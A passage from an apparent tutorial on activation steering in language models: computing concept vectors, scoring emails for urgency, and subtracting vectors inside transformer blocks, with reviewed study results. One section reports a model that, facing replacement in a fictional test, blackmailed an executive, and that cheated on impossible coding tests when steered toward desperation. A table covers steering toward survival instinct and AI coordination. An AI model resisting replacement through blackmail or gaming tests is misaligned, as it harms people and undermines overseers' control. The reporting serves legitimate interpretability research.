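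For the payment company, the desired reply to an urgent request could be the decision the model makes on the calm version of the same request. This would directly target urgency's influence on the decision, which no other estimator in this section does. However, training could produce a vector that reduces approvals of urgent requests by making "Refuse" more likely regardless of urgency. The training set would therefore need calm requests whose decisions must not change and urgent requests that the model should still approve.

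A vector trained this way may also be useless for scoring, because the loss does not require its dot product with a hidden state to rise with urgency. Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added.

### Taking a vector from a single neuron

There is also a way to get a steering vector without computing one. The feed-forward part of a transformer block consists of neurons, and each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is:

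feed-forward output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The activities a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the input, but the output vectors w₁, w₂ and so on are columns of the model's weight matrix, so anyone with the weights can copy one and use it for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what their output vectors contribute. This method needs no contrast pairs, labels or training, and it optimises only the match between a neuron and a description of the concept.

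Researchers had largely given up on individual neurons because many of them respond to several unrelated inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons add to the stream rather than what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model contributes "John" to two unrelated answers, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John", so searching such descriptions alone would have missed it. In practice, the neuron's activation is always negative when it fires, so it adds the reverse of its weight column. Using the column without flipping its sign would steer the model away from "John".

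### Which vectors steer best

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write that the field lacks consistent evaluation across tasks and datasets. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be ranked together, and only comparisons within a single experiment are of much use.

Zhao and colleagues ran one such comparison, steering Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours and testing each on 50 prompts. The figures below show the increase, in percentage points, in the share of outputs that showed the behaviour. The denoised version keeps 1,000 features.

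| Behaviour | Linear probe | Difference of means | Denoised difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 24 | 38 | 46 |
| Refusing | 32 | 34 | 32 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Accepting correction | 14 | 14 | 18 |

The difference of means matched or beat the probe on five of the six behaviours, and denoising improved the difference of means on five. But each prompt counts for 2 points, so denoising changed the result by between one and four prompts per behaviour. Denoising also didn't reliably help probes. For coordination with other AIs, it reduced the probe's 24 points to between 4 and 12, depending on the number of features kept. When Zhao and colleagues gradually restored the discarded features, success generally declined, which supports their view that those features are mostly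 noise. Still, these results are weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder is worth using.

Probability weighting has somewhat better support. Cyberey and colleagues compared it with the difference of means on eight models by correlating each vector's projections with the model's own gender score, s. The weighted vector had the higher correlation in six models and tied in two. Weighting raised the correlation from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.69 to 0.88 in Qwen-7B. The difference of means did badly in Qwen-7B partly because it scored some sentences as female that the model associated with men. This test favours the weighted vector, since its weights also come from s. Steering provides a more independent comparison. Removing the projection onto the weighted vector left less gender bias than removing the projection onto the difference of means in six models, the same amount in one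 and slightly more in one.

Hewitt argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better than differences of means, with less damage to text quality and fewer effects on unrelated behaviour. He cites two earlier papers by other groups and his own companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* (2026). Training a vector for a task should help with that task, so a poor result from one estimator doesn't show that steering itself fails. The vector that scored zero in Clark's comparison was computed by plain arithmetic on hidden states, and a trained vector added at the same place might have done better.

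Shone and Dunlap report that neuron output vectors steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do, and these vectors take less computation because they are columns copied from the weight matrix. By trained methods they mean tools that need labelled examples or a learned dictionary of features, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Hewitt's ranking of gradient descent above the difference of means. If copied columns work this well, choosing where to intervene may matter more than estimating the vector precisely. The company would still have to find a neuron for urgency in its own model, and there may not be a good one.

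The difference of means is the obvious first method for 200 matched pairs. Fitting a ridge probe to the same hidden states takes only seconds more, and the company can compare the two results by taking the dot product of their unit vectors, which is 0.96 in the invented example. A much lower value would be a reason to recheck the prompts for something like the exclamation mark, although noise across thousands of entries can also lower it. Gradient descent is worth trying only if the company decides to edit the model and the simpler vector is too weak.

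## Scoring how strongly an input expresses the attribute

With a unit-length vector, the company can score emails that it didn't use to build it, as long as it keeps the same prompt wrapper, token and block. On the invented vector u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the average urgent prompt scores 7 and the average calm prompt scores 2. A new email with the hidden state (4, 2, 1) scores

4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 4

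Since (4 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 0.4, the email lies 40% of the way from the calm average to the urgent one.

The company could use this number to support claims about presence, order or amount, each stronger than the last. A claim about presence is that the email is urgent, or that it isn't. A claim about order, such as that this email is more urgent than yesterday's, requires scores that rise with urgency. A claim about amount, such as that the email is "40% urgent", also requires equal steps in the score to mean equal steps in urgency. Researchers have good evidence for claims about presence, some for claims about order, and almost none for claims about amount.

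### Projection and cosine

The cosine score divides the projection score by the length of the hidden state:

cosine score = (h · u) / length of h

The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the hidden state and the concept vector. The hidden states below are invented.

| Hidden state | Length | Projection score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm average (2, 1, 2) | 3.00 | 2 | 0.67 |
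| Urgent average (5, 5, 2) | 7.35 | 7 | 0.95 |
| New email (4, 2, 1) | 4.58 | 4 | 0.87 |
| The same, twice as long (8, 4, 2) | 9.17 | 8 | 0.87 |
| The same, with more unrelated content (4, 2, 9) | 10.05 | 4 | 0.40 |

The new email is about 70% of the way from calm to urgent by cosine, compared with 40% by projection. The two scores can also rank inputs differently. Doubling the hidden state's length raises its projection score above the urgent average, but its cosine score stays below the urgent average. Adding unrelated content leaves the projection score at 4 but lowers the cosine score below the calm average.

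The cosine has the advantage of ignoring a hidden state's length, which matters less to later blocks than its direction because the model rescales the residual stream. The projection has the advantage that content perpendicular to the vector doesn't affect it. Zou and colleagues use the projection, and Hazenoot and colleagues use the cosine for their concept vectors. With a fixed wrapper and token, the hidden states' lengths probably won't vary much. The company could compute both scores and read the emails on which they disagree.

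### Why the number has no unit and no zero

A projection score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same model and block. Hidden states differ in size between models and between blocks of one model, so a score of 4 at block 20 isn't comparable with a 4 at block 30. The zero point is also arbitrary, because everything else in the hidden state adds an offset.

For one model, Qwen-3-14B, Hazenoot and colleagues found that the cosine scores of 500 sentences averaged −0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so most were negative. Yet a sentence about the environment scored higher than one on another subject 98% of the time. Treating a negative score as "not about the environment" would have misclassified most of the environmental sentences.

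An email scores 0% if it matches the average for the calm prompts and 100% if it matches the average for the urgent ones, so the scale depends on the prompts the company chose. If the urgent prompts had been more extreme and averaged 12 instead of 7, the same email would score 20% instead of 40%. The company should therefore use the same reference prompts for every email. It should also expect some emails to score below 0% or above 100%.

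### Combining tokens and blocks

If the company scores every token of an email, it has to combine the scores. Suppose 96 tokens of a 100-token email score 2 and the four tokens of "within the next hour" score 12. The average is 2.4 and the maximum is 12. The average better measures how much of the email concerns urgency, while the maximum is better for finding a single demand for haste, though one odd token can determine it. Averaging the projection scores gives the same result as projecting the average hidden state, because the dot product is linear. This isn't true of the maximum or of cosine scores.

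Combining scores from several blocks takes more care, because each block has its own concept vector and a plain average of projection scores would give more weight to blocks with longer hidden states. Hazenoot and colleagues average cosine scores across blocks when they use concept vectors. When they use linear probes, they train one per block, then train a second classifier to weight the probes' scores. They train this classifier only on scores for sentences the probes hadn't seen, because a probe's scores on its own training sentences make it look more reliable than it is. The company can avoid combining scores by using a single block.

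### Is the attribute present?

A yes-or-no claim requires a threshold. The midpoint between the invented averages is 4.5, which would classify the new email as calm. But the midpoint is sensible only if the two groups are equally spread out and both kinds of error are equally harmful. A company worried about forged requests might prefer a lower threshold, which would miss fewer urgent emails.

As with the token and the block, the company should choose the threshold on different emails from those on which it reports accuracy. Hazenoot and colleagues chose thresholds on 500 validation sentences and applied them to 500 test sentences. Choosing the thresholds on the test sentences instead would have raised the reported accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 at most.

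Their study, from August 2026, is the most thorough comparison of ways to detect a concept in text from hidden states. It uses sentences from company reports and news articles on three themes: environmental, social and governance. For each theme, three expert annotators had labelled 2,000 sentences as relevant or not. Hazenoot and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B. They computed concept vectors with the Recursive Feature Machine and compared them with linear probes on the same models' hidden states. They also tested methods that don't use these hidden states:

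- An embedding model, which turns a whole sentence into one vector, followed by a trained classifier.
- A classifier trained on weighted counts of single words and word pairs.
- A classifier trained on the share of a sentence's words that appear in a list of 16 terms.
- The model's own answer to a yes-or-no question about the theme, scored by the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The table gives accuracy in percent. For methods run on all four language models, it shows the best model's result. The fine-tuned classifiers come from the researchers who published the dataset. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

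| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fine-tuned for the theme | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.7 |
| Linear probe | 95.1 | 92.2 | 86.4 |
| Embedding model | 94.3 | 92.5 | 83.6 |
| Concept vector | 93.6 | 86.8 | 84.6 |
| Model's own answer | 93.0 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
| Weighted word counts | 88.3 | 86.5 | 85.6 |
| Word list | 77.1 | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| Always answering "no" | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 |

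The best probes came within 0.6, 1.2 and 3.3 points of the fine-tuned classifiers. The figures for concept vectors and the models' own answers come from the 500 test sentences, and the others from repeated splits of all 2,000, so small gaps between rows mean little. When Hazenoot and colleagues compared the methods on the same test sentences, the probe beat both the concept vector and the model's own answer in all twelve combinations of model and theme, by averages of 4.3 and 6.1 points.

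The probe probably does better partly because the hidden states contain information that the model's answer doesn't show, as Hazenoot and colleagues conclude. But the comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on 1,000 labels that show what the annotators count as relevant, whereas the model was given only a question. Llama's answers about the environment were right 86.4% of the time, yet they gave a relevant sentence a higher score than an irrelevant one 96.9% of the time. Llama had ranked the sentences well, but the 50% cut-off was in the wrong place. A company that asks its model about urgency could therefore gain a lot by choosing a better threshold for the answers. The probe still ranked sentences better on average, and it didn't need many labels. With 100 labels, it matched or beat the accuracy of the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations, and with 250 it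 did so in eleven.

Some of the remaining errors may be labeling mistakes by the annotators, since all three agreed on only 87% of the governance sentences. One sentence counted among the most confident errors is about directors' legal duty to disclose conflicts of interest, but the dataset labels it as unrelated to governance.

#### Detection from vocabulary alone

On governance, weighted word counts came within a point of the best probe. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction represents anything beyond vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this more directly by repeating four published analyses with word embeddings instead of hidden states. He represented each text by the average of its words' vectors.

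In one analysis, Barenholtz used short stories about emotions that the writer was not allowed to name. For each of twelve emotions, he computed a direction by the difference of means, much as one would from hidden states. A story about an emotion scored higher on that emotion's direction than a story about another emotion 84 to 88% of the time. A similar direction worked about as well for separating sentences describing pain from matched sentences about experiences such as fear and sadness. Language models still did better on several of his tests, sometimes by a lot.

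If a score accurately identifies urgent emails, it may not matter whether it relies on vocabulary, unless someone is trying to evade it. A forger could create time pressure without using any of the usual words, and a score that depended on those words would miss the email. The company could train a word-count classifier on its own emails in a few minutes and check whether the projection score does better, especially on emails with unusual wording.

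#### How much the wrapper matters

Hazenoot and colleagues also tried seven prompt wrappers on the governance sentences with three of the models. The concept vector's accuracy varied by 7.6 to 9 points between the best and worst wrappers. The gap was 3.2 to 4.8 points for a probe on the last token and 0.6 to 2.4 points for a probe on the average over all tokens.

The lowest scores came mostly from the bare sentence and from a short question. Wrappers that defined governance, for example by mentioning board structures and ethics codes, scored higher. Small changes of wording made less difference; replacing "discuss governance" with "address Governance" changed accuracy by at most 2.8 points. The best wrapper for the concept vector varied by model. For the payment company, the results for governance suggest using a wrapper that defines urgency, for example by mentioning a near deadline or a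 loss if payment is late.

### Is there more of it here than there?

A detector that accurately separates urgent emails from non-urgent ones could still rank two urgent emails in the wrong order. Testing the ranking requires texts that differ in how urgent they are, or at least something that should vary with urgency.

Zou and colleagues used truthfulness scores in an early test of simple ordering, in which the right answer to a multiple-choice question only had to score higher than the wrong ones. The standard method picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and it was right 30% of the time with the largest LLaMA-2-Chat model. Projection scores from the same model picked the right answer more than twice as often. However, ranking a true answer above a false one gives little evidence about whether scores can separate two degrees of urgency.

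#### Comparing scores with outcomes

In *LLM-Measure*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024) proposed projection scores as a measurement tool for social science. To measure how hawkish a Federal Reserve text is, meaning how strongly it favours tight monetary policy, they prompted LLaMA-2-Chat 13B twice with each of 64 sample texts, asking once what makes the text sound hawkish and once what makes it sound dovish. They applied PCA to the differences between the two sets of hidden states, then scored every text using a neutral prompt that mentions both sides.

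The scores were checked against outcomes that should be related to the concept. The figures below show how much each outcome changed, in its own units, when the score rose by one standard deviation.

| Concept and texts | Outcome | Projection score | Model's own rating | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkishness, 62 Federal Reserve documents | 10-year Treasury yield | 0.382 | 0.159 | 0.252 |
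| Innovation, 5,237 yearly company records | Research spending | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| Information overload, 10,000 hotel reviews | Helpfulness votes | −0.044 | 0.024 | −0.018 |

The projection score correlated most strongly with the outcome in two cases and nearly the most strongly in the third. For the reviews, where more overload should mean fewer helpfulness votes, the model's own rating of overload was associated with more votes. These results are some evidence that the projection scores order texts sensibly. But a stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean a better measure. The Treasury analysis had no control variables, so a score that partly measured talk of inflation could have predicted yields just as well.

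Yang and colleagues also reworded their definitions and repeated the scoring. For the hotel reviews, the old and new projection scores correlated at 0.958, compared with 0.539 for the model's own ratings. Some of that gap may be random variation, because they generated the ratings at a setting that lets a model answer the same prompt differently. Their result is compatible with the large effect of wrappers in Hazenoot and colleagues' study, because Yang and colleagues replaced one full definition with another, while the largest gaps between wrappers came from leaving the definition out.

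They also treat a positive score as hawkish and a negative one as dovish without enough support. They centred the differences before PCA, which can remove the signal they wanted, and they had to read the highest- and lowest-scoring examples to decide which end was hawkish.

#### Counting relevant sentences

Hazenoot and colleagues tested whether the score ranks texts by how much of their content is about the theme. They built ten-sentence paragraphs containing from zero to ten sentences about the theme, and computed the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences. A correlation of 1 means the score ranks the paragraphs perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

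| Method | All paragraphs | Only mixed paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over tokens | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| Probe, with the most accurate choice of tokens | 0.61 to 0.89 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| Average of five concept vectors | 0.41 to 0.83 | 0.15 to 0.79 |

The ranges cover the twelve combinations of model and theme. The mixed paragraphs are the harder test because they exclude paragraphs where none or all of the sentences are relevant.

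The scores clearly rise with the number of relevant sentences. But an average over tokens should do well on this test almost by construction, because each relevant sentence adds more high-scoring tokens to the average. The test also measures how much of a text concerns the theme, not how intense any sentence is. An email that says "pay within the hour" once is more urgent than one that says "whenever you get round to it" five times, even though the second has more sentences about timing.

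#### Changing one number

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to measuring intensity. To make their vectors, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each story with a character who feels that emotion. They averaged the hidden states in each story from the 50th token on, averaged the results over all the stories for an emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which the hidden states of emotionally neutral dialogues vary, to reduce the effect of unrelated content.

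Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model the message "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain" and raised X from a safe dose to a dangerous one. They scored the last token before the model's reply. They report that the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell as the dose approached life-threatening levels. The message names no emotion and only the dose changes, so a count of fearful words could not produce this result.

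A related test shows where in the model the difference appears. A cheerful user reports having taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of the drug and asks for more. Early blocks showed no systematic difference between the two messages at the digit. In later blocks, the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, and the difference was greatest just before the reply. This is consistent with the model combining the number with the drug's name to work out the danger.

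This is the best available evidence that a score can follow degrees of an attribute, though it covers emotion concepts in one model. The company can copy the test without collecting ratings by scoring "Please pay invoice 4417 within X hours" for values of X from 1 to 500 and checking that the urgency score falls steadily as X increases. It should also try a sentence where the number doesn't affect urgency, such as "Please pay invoice 4417 for X chairs". If the score changes just as much for this sentence, it is probably measuring the size of the number.

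The choice of token affects what the score measures. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion scores at the end of the user's message with scores at the last token before the reply, and found a correlation of only 0.11. The score just before the reply predicted the reply's emotion better (0.87) than the score at the end of the message did (0.59). So a score at the last token before the reply may mostly measure the tone of the answer the model is about to give. If a model tends to answer frantic customers calmly, a frantic email could get a low score there. The concept template avoids much of this problem because the answer it calls for is the amount of urgency.

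#### What happened when they steered with the same vectors

To find out whether their vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues also added them to the hidden states. They asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.71). Adding that vector while the model processed the text about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74, and adding the vector lowered the rating by 303 points on average. Across 35 emotions, a vector's correlation with the ratings closely predicted the effect of adding it (a correlation of 0.85). For other attributes, a vector that measures the attribute well may have no effect on behaviour when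 added.

They also steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where the model, acting as an email assistant, learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail in 22% of runs. The steering strength below is 5% of the typical length of a hidden state.

| Vector | Blackmail when added | Blackmail when subtracted |
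|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

In coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted at twice that strength, and about 70% of the time with it added. Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

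Adding more of an emotion vector didn't always increase its effect. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Similarly, in the payment case, an email with a higher urgency score might affect the decision less.

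### How much of it is there?

To say how urgent an email is, the company would have to calibrate the score by matching its values to a scale that people understand. It could have several people rate 200 varied emails from 0 to 10 and check how well the raters agree. It would then use half of the emails to fit a rising curve that predicts the average rating from the score, and the other half to measure the curve's error.

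Suppose, in another invented example, that emails scoring 2 get an average rating of 1, those scoring 4 get a 6, and those scoring 7 get an 8. The scores and ratings rank the emails in the same order. But an email scoring 4 is 40% of the way from calm to urgent by score and 71% of the way by rating, since (6 − 1)/(8 − 1) = 0.71. Without the curve, the company would have underestimated that email's urgency. The curve holds only for one model, wrapper, token and block, so the company would have to refit it after changing any of these.

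None of these studies calibrated its scores in this way. Hazenoot and colleagues say they couldn't, because datasets on their three themes have only yes-or-no labels. Sofroniew and colleagues did use human ratings, but of emotion words. Across 45 emotions, the main direction in which their vectors differ correlated at 0.81 with ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and another direction correlated at 0.66 with ratings of its intensity. This shows that the vectors are arranged sensibly relative to each other, but not that a text with twice the score is twice as emotional. Sofroniew and colleagues also expect that simple word embeddings might give a similar arrangement.

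Older research that Barenholtz cites gives some reason for optimism, because projections of word embeddings recovered people's ratings of the size, danger and temperature of things. Weak validation is also a problem for measurements other than projection scores. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) examined measurements that language models had generated for papers in top journals, and found the checks on them inconsistent and limited.

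Calibrating the score against human ratings also doesn't show whether it measures the raters' idea of urgency or the model's. Suppose that raters give the urgent care clinic's bill a 1 and the curve predicts an 8. The vector may be responding to the word "urgent" in the clinic's name while the model handles the bill correctly. Or the model may be treating the bill as urgent, in which case the score accurately reflects the model's mistake. The company could send the model the same bill with the clinic renamed and compare the decisions. If the original name makes approval more likely, the model is probably misreading the bill. If the decisions don't change, both explanations remain possible, because the model may misread the bill's urgency without this affecting its decision.

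## Subtracting the vector at transformer blocks

To reduce urgency's influence on approvals, the company has to change the model's hidden states while it processes an email. This takes one line of code, which has three common versions. The simplest version leaves the hidden states for urgent and calm emails as far apart as before.

### Three edits

In these formulas, h is a hidden state, v is the difference of means, u is v scaled to length 1, and h · u is the projection score.

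- Fixed subtraction takes the same multiple of the vector away from every hidden state: h′ = h − k v
- Projection removal takes away exactly the part that lies along the vector: h′ = h − (h · u) u
- The affine edit moves the projection score to a chosen reference value c: h′ = h − (h · u − c) u

Projection removal is the affine edit with c = 0. The code in the vgel.me tutorial shows where such a line goes. A model runs as a loop over its blocks, and the edit sits inside the loop:

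```
for b in blocks:
    h = b(h)                          # hidden states after block b
    if b in edited_blocks:
        s = dot(h, u[b])              # projection score of each token
        h = h - k * v[b]              # fixed subtraction
        # h = h - s * u[b]            # or projection removal
        # h = h - (s - c[b]) * u[b]   # or the affine edit
```

In the invented example, v is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The urgent prompts score 7 on average and the calm ones score 2. The table shows what each edit does to the new email (4, 2, 1), which scores 4, and to the two averages.

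| Edit | New email becomes | Its score | Urgent average | Calm average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Fixed subtraction, k = 1 | (1, −2, 1) | −1 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| Projection removal | (1.6, −1.2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Affine edit to the calm average | (2.8, 0.4, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Affine edit to the midpoint | (4.3, 2.4, 1) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Fixed subtraction and projection removal both push the new email's score below those of the calm group. The two calm prompts score 1.4 and 2.6, so zero isn't a neutral target. Later blocks then receive a hidden state unlike those of ordinary calm emails, which can damage the model's output. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) chose the affine edit for their hiring study partly because zeroing the race and gender scores left some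 models unable to give valid answers.

The affine edit to the midpoint raises the new email's score from 4 to 4.5, so removing urgency does not always lower a score. Both affine edits close the gap between the calm and urgent averages, so the choice between them affects the level of the scores but not the influence of urgency. Using the calm average as the reference value should make the model treat every email roughly like an unhurried one. Using the midpoint changes calm emails as well as urgent ones, but it moves neither average by more than 2.5.

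### Why fixed subtraction leaves the gap open

Take any two hidden states, h₁ from an urgent email and h₂ from its calm version. After fixed subtraction their difference is

(h₁ − k v) − (h₂ − k v) = h₁ − h₂

Subtracting the same vector from both hidden states doesn't change the difference between them, along u or in any other direction, whatever the strength k. Projection removal and the affine edit don't have this problem because they subtract more from the urgent email's hidden state than from the calm one's.

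Fixed subtraction can still change the gap in the model's decisions, but only through nonlinear processing after the edited block. Suppose the probability of approval follows an S-shaped curve:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − m))

The constant m is the score at which the model approves half of the requests. These invented cases use the average scores. Fixed subtraction lowers one from 7 to 2 and the other from 2 to −3.

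| m | Before: urgent, calm | Gap before | After: urgent, calm | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 92%, 8% | 85 points | 8%, 0.1% | 8 points |
| −0.5 | 99.9%, 92% | 8 points | 92%, 8% | 85 points |

In the upper row, the gap shrinks because after the subtraction the model refuses nearly every request, including the legitimate ones. In the lower row, the same subtraction makes the effect of urgency about eleven times as large. Before the edit, the model approved almost all of these requests, so urgency could make little difference. The subtraction moved them to the steep part of the curve, where urgency has a larger effect on approval.

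*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the S-shaped curve. In its simplified language model, where each concept is a separate set of words, the probability of the target concept follows such a curve as the strength of a fixed addition increases. A payment decision is more complicated, but the company should expect the effect of a fixed subtraction to depend on how close each request is to the border between approval and refusal.

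The rescaling before the next block is also nonlinear and can widen the gap. It gives every hidden state about the same length, so the component along u that the block receives depends on the cosine score. In the invented numbers, fixed subtraction lowers one average's cosine score from 0.95 to 0.67 and the other's from 0.67 to −0.80, which widens the gap from 0.29 to 1.47. A real hidden state contains much more than urgency, so the subtraction would usually change its length less and this effect would be weaker.

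Fixed subtraction therefore makes a model act as if everything were less urgent, which can be useful, for example, when the model is generally too hasty. For a company that wants urgent and calm versions of a request to get the same decision, projection removal or the affine edit is a better starting point.

The company could also apply fixed subtraction only to emails that score above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.5, the urgent average would drop to 2 and the calm average would stay at 2. But an email scoring 4.6 would drop to −0.4 while one scoring 4.4 would stay at 4.4, so the order of borderline emails would reverse. The affine edit avoids this because the amount it removes varies smoothly with the score.

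### One block or many

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so if the company subtracts a vector after block 20, it stays subtracted in all later blocks unless one of them adds it back. Repeated fixed subtractions therefore accumulate. If the company subtracts v after each of five blocks, and the blocks add no urgency in between, the new email's score falls from 4 to −21. The vgel.me code edits 13 consecutive blocks by default, so a coefficient of 2 there changes the hidden state much more than a coefficient of 2 at one block. Dividing the coefficient by the number of edited blocks is a reasonable correction.

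Projection removal doesn't accumulate in this way. Suppose it removes 4 units of urgency after block 20, and block 21 processes the deadline again and adds 1.5 units back. The next removal takes out those 1.5 units, and the score returns to zero. Projection removal is therefore safer than fixed subtraction for editing many blocks, and repeating it across blocks stops the model from rebuilding the attribute along the vector. However, the model can't use that direction for anything else either. If the direction also helps to represent due dates, for instance, the model may become worse at telling which invoices are overdue.

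Editing several blocks is also difficult because the company computed its vectors from the unedited model. An edit at block 20 changes the hidden states at block 21, so the vector for block 21 may no longer fit. Zou and colleagues saw this effect with contrast vectors, which they compute for each input by running it with two opposite prompts and taking the difference between the hidden states. They found contrast vectors much stronger than a single vector for all inputs, but changes at early blocks can weaken the effect of contrast vectors computed in advance for later blocks. Zou and colleagues therefore edit the earliest block, compute the vector for the next one with that edit in place, and continue upwards. This adds computation for every input.

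With one vector per block for all emails, the company can do this work in advance:

1. Compute the vector for the earliest block from the 200 pairs.
2. Switch on the edit at that block and run all the pairs again.
3. Compute the next block's vector from the new hidden states, and repeat.

The block where the attribute is easiest to read may not be the best one to edit. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer at a time in BERT, an older language model. The removal had only a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes had read parts of speech best at earlier layers. The company should therefore choose its editing block by how the edit changes the decisions, even if another block gives the most accurate scores.

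The company may also want to remove another attribute, such as the sender's gender. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that stacked interventions can strengthen or cancel one another. For example, suppose the unit vector for gender has a dot product of 0.3 with u. After the company removes urgency, the email scores 0 on urgency and 4 on gender. Removing the gender part then changes the urgency score to −4 × 0.3 = −1.2. The company can avoid this by first making the gender vector perpendicular to u and then removing both.

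### All tokens or some

Subtracting the vector only at the last token leaves the urgency in the hidden states of "within the hour", and attention in the next block can copy it back to the last token. Subtracting the vector at every token of the email removes the attribute where it first appears. For a long reply, the subtraction should also cover the tokens the model generates, because each new token passes through the same blocks.

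The affine edit's reference value depends on which tokens the company measured, so applying one value to every token can introduce errors. The calm average of 2 comes from the last token of the prompt, but the word "invoice" in the middle of a calm email might normally score −3. Moving it to 2 would add urgency that wasn't there. The company should compute the reference value from the tokens it plans to edit. Karvonen and Marks do this by averaging over all token positions.

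The prompt matters for the same reason. The company recorded the hidden states using a prompt about how urgent the message is, but the model makes its payment decisions with a different prompt. The vector may still work there, but the averages will probably differ from 7 and 2. The company could run the 200 pairs through the decision prompt to get usable reference values and a new vector to compare with the old one.

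### Choosing the strength

The effect of a given subtraction strength depends on the length of the hidden state. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that hidden states tend to get longer from block to block, because each block adds to the stream. Models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 then use RMSNorm to rescale them all to the same length before each part of a block. A subtraction of strength 5 can therefore change a hidden state of length 20 considerably but barely affect one of length 200.

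*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* deals with this by setting the strength as a fraction of each hidden state's own length. For subtraction, the formula becomes

h′ = h − k × (length of h) × u

The new email's hidden state has a length of 4.58, so k = 0.5 subtracts 2.29 units along u. A given k therefore produces a comparable change at every block and in every model. The experiments used values of k from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

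In the invented numbers, this version also narrows the gap. The urgent average has a length of 7.35 and the calm one a length of 3, so k = 0.5 lowers their scores from 7 and 2 to about 3.3 and 0.5. But the gap narrows only because the urgent hidden states are longer than the calm ones, which probably isn't true in a real model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes given only the direction of a hidden state did about as well as probes given the whole state, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. If urgency is similar, a relative strength makes blocks comparable but leaves the gap about the same size.

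The length of the hidden states still affects how well a steered model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva turned hidden states towards a concept until they reached a chosen cosine score, then varied only their length. At a cosine score of 0.7, the highest they tried, the model predicted text best in every test when the hidden states were 20% longer than the originals. A modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the steering effect. This is a reason to be wary of methods that always restore the original length. However, Aparin and Gaintseva were adding a concept strongly, and removing one usually requires a smaller turn.

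Increasing the strength doesn't always increase the effect. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied, the probability of most words rises with the strength of a fixed added vector, reaches a peak and then falls. Words outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than words inside it, so at some strengths the target concept dominates and the output is still varied. Beyond that range, the probability is concentrated on a few words. The peak strength differs between contexts, so no single strength is best for all inputs. Their experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

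The vgel.me tutorial gives an example of a subtraction that was slightly too strong. The prompt was a question about what to tell the boss after oversleeping because of a party. With the honesty vector at a coefficient of −2, the model answered that the sky was green and that it had gone out on the moon. At −1.5, it produced a plausible lie about a work event.

Projection removal needs no strength setting, but the company can add one:

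h′ = h − k (h · u) u

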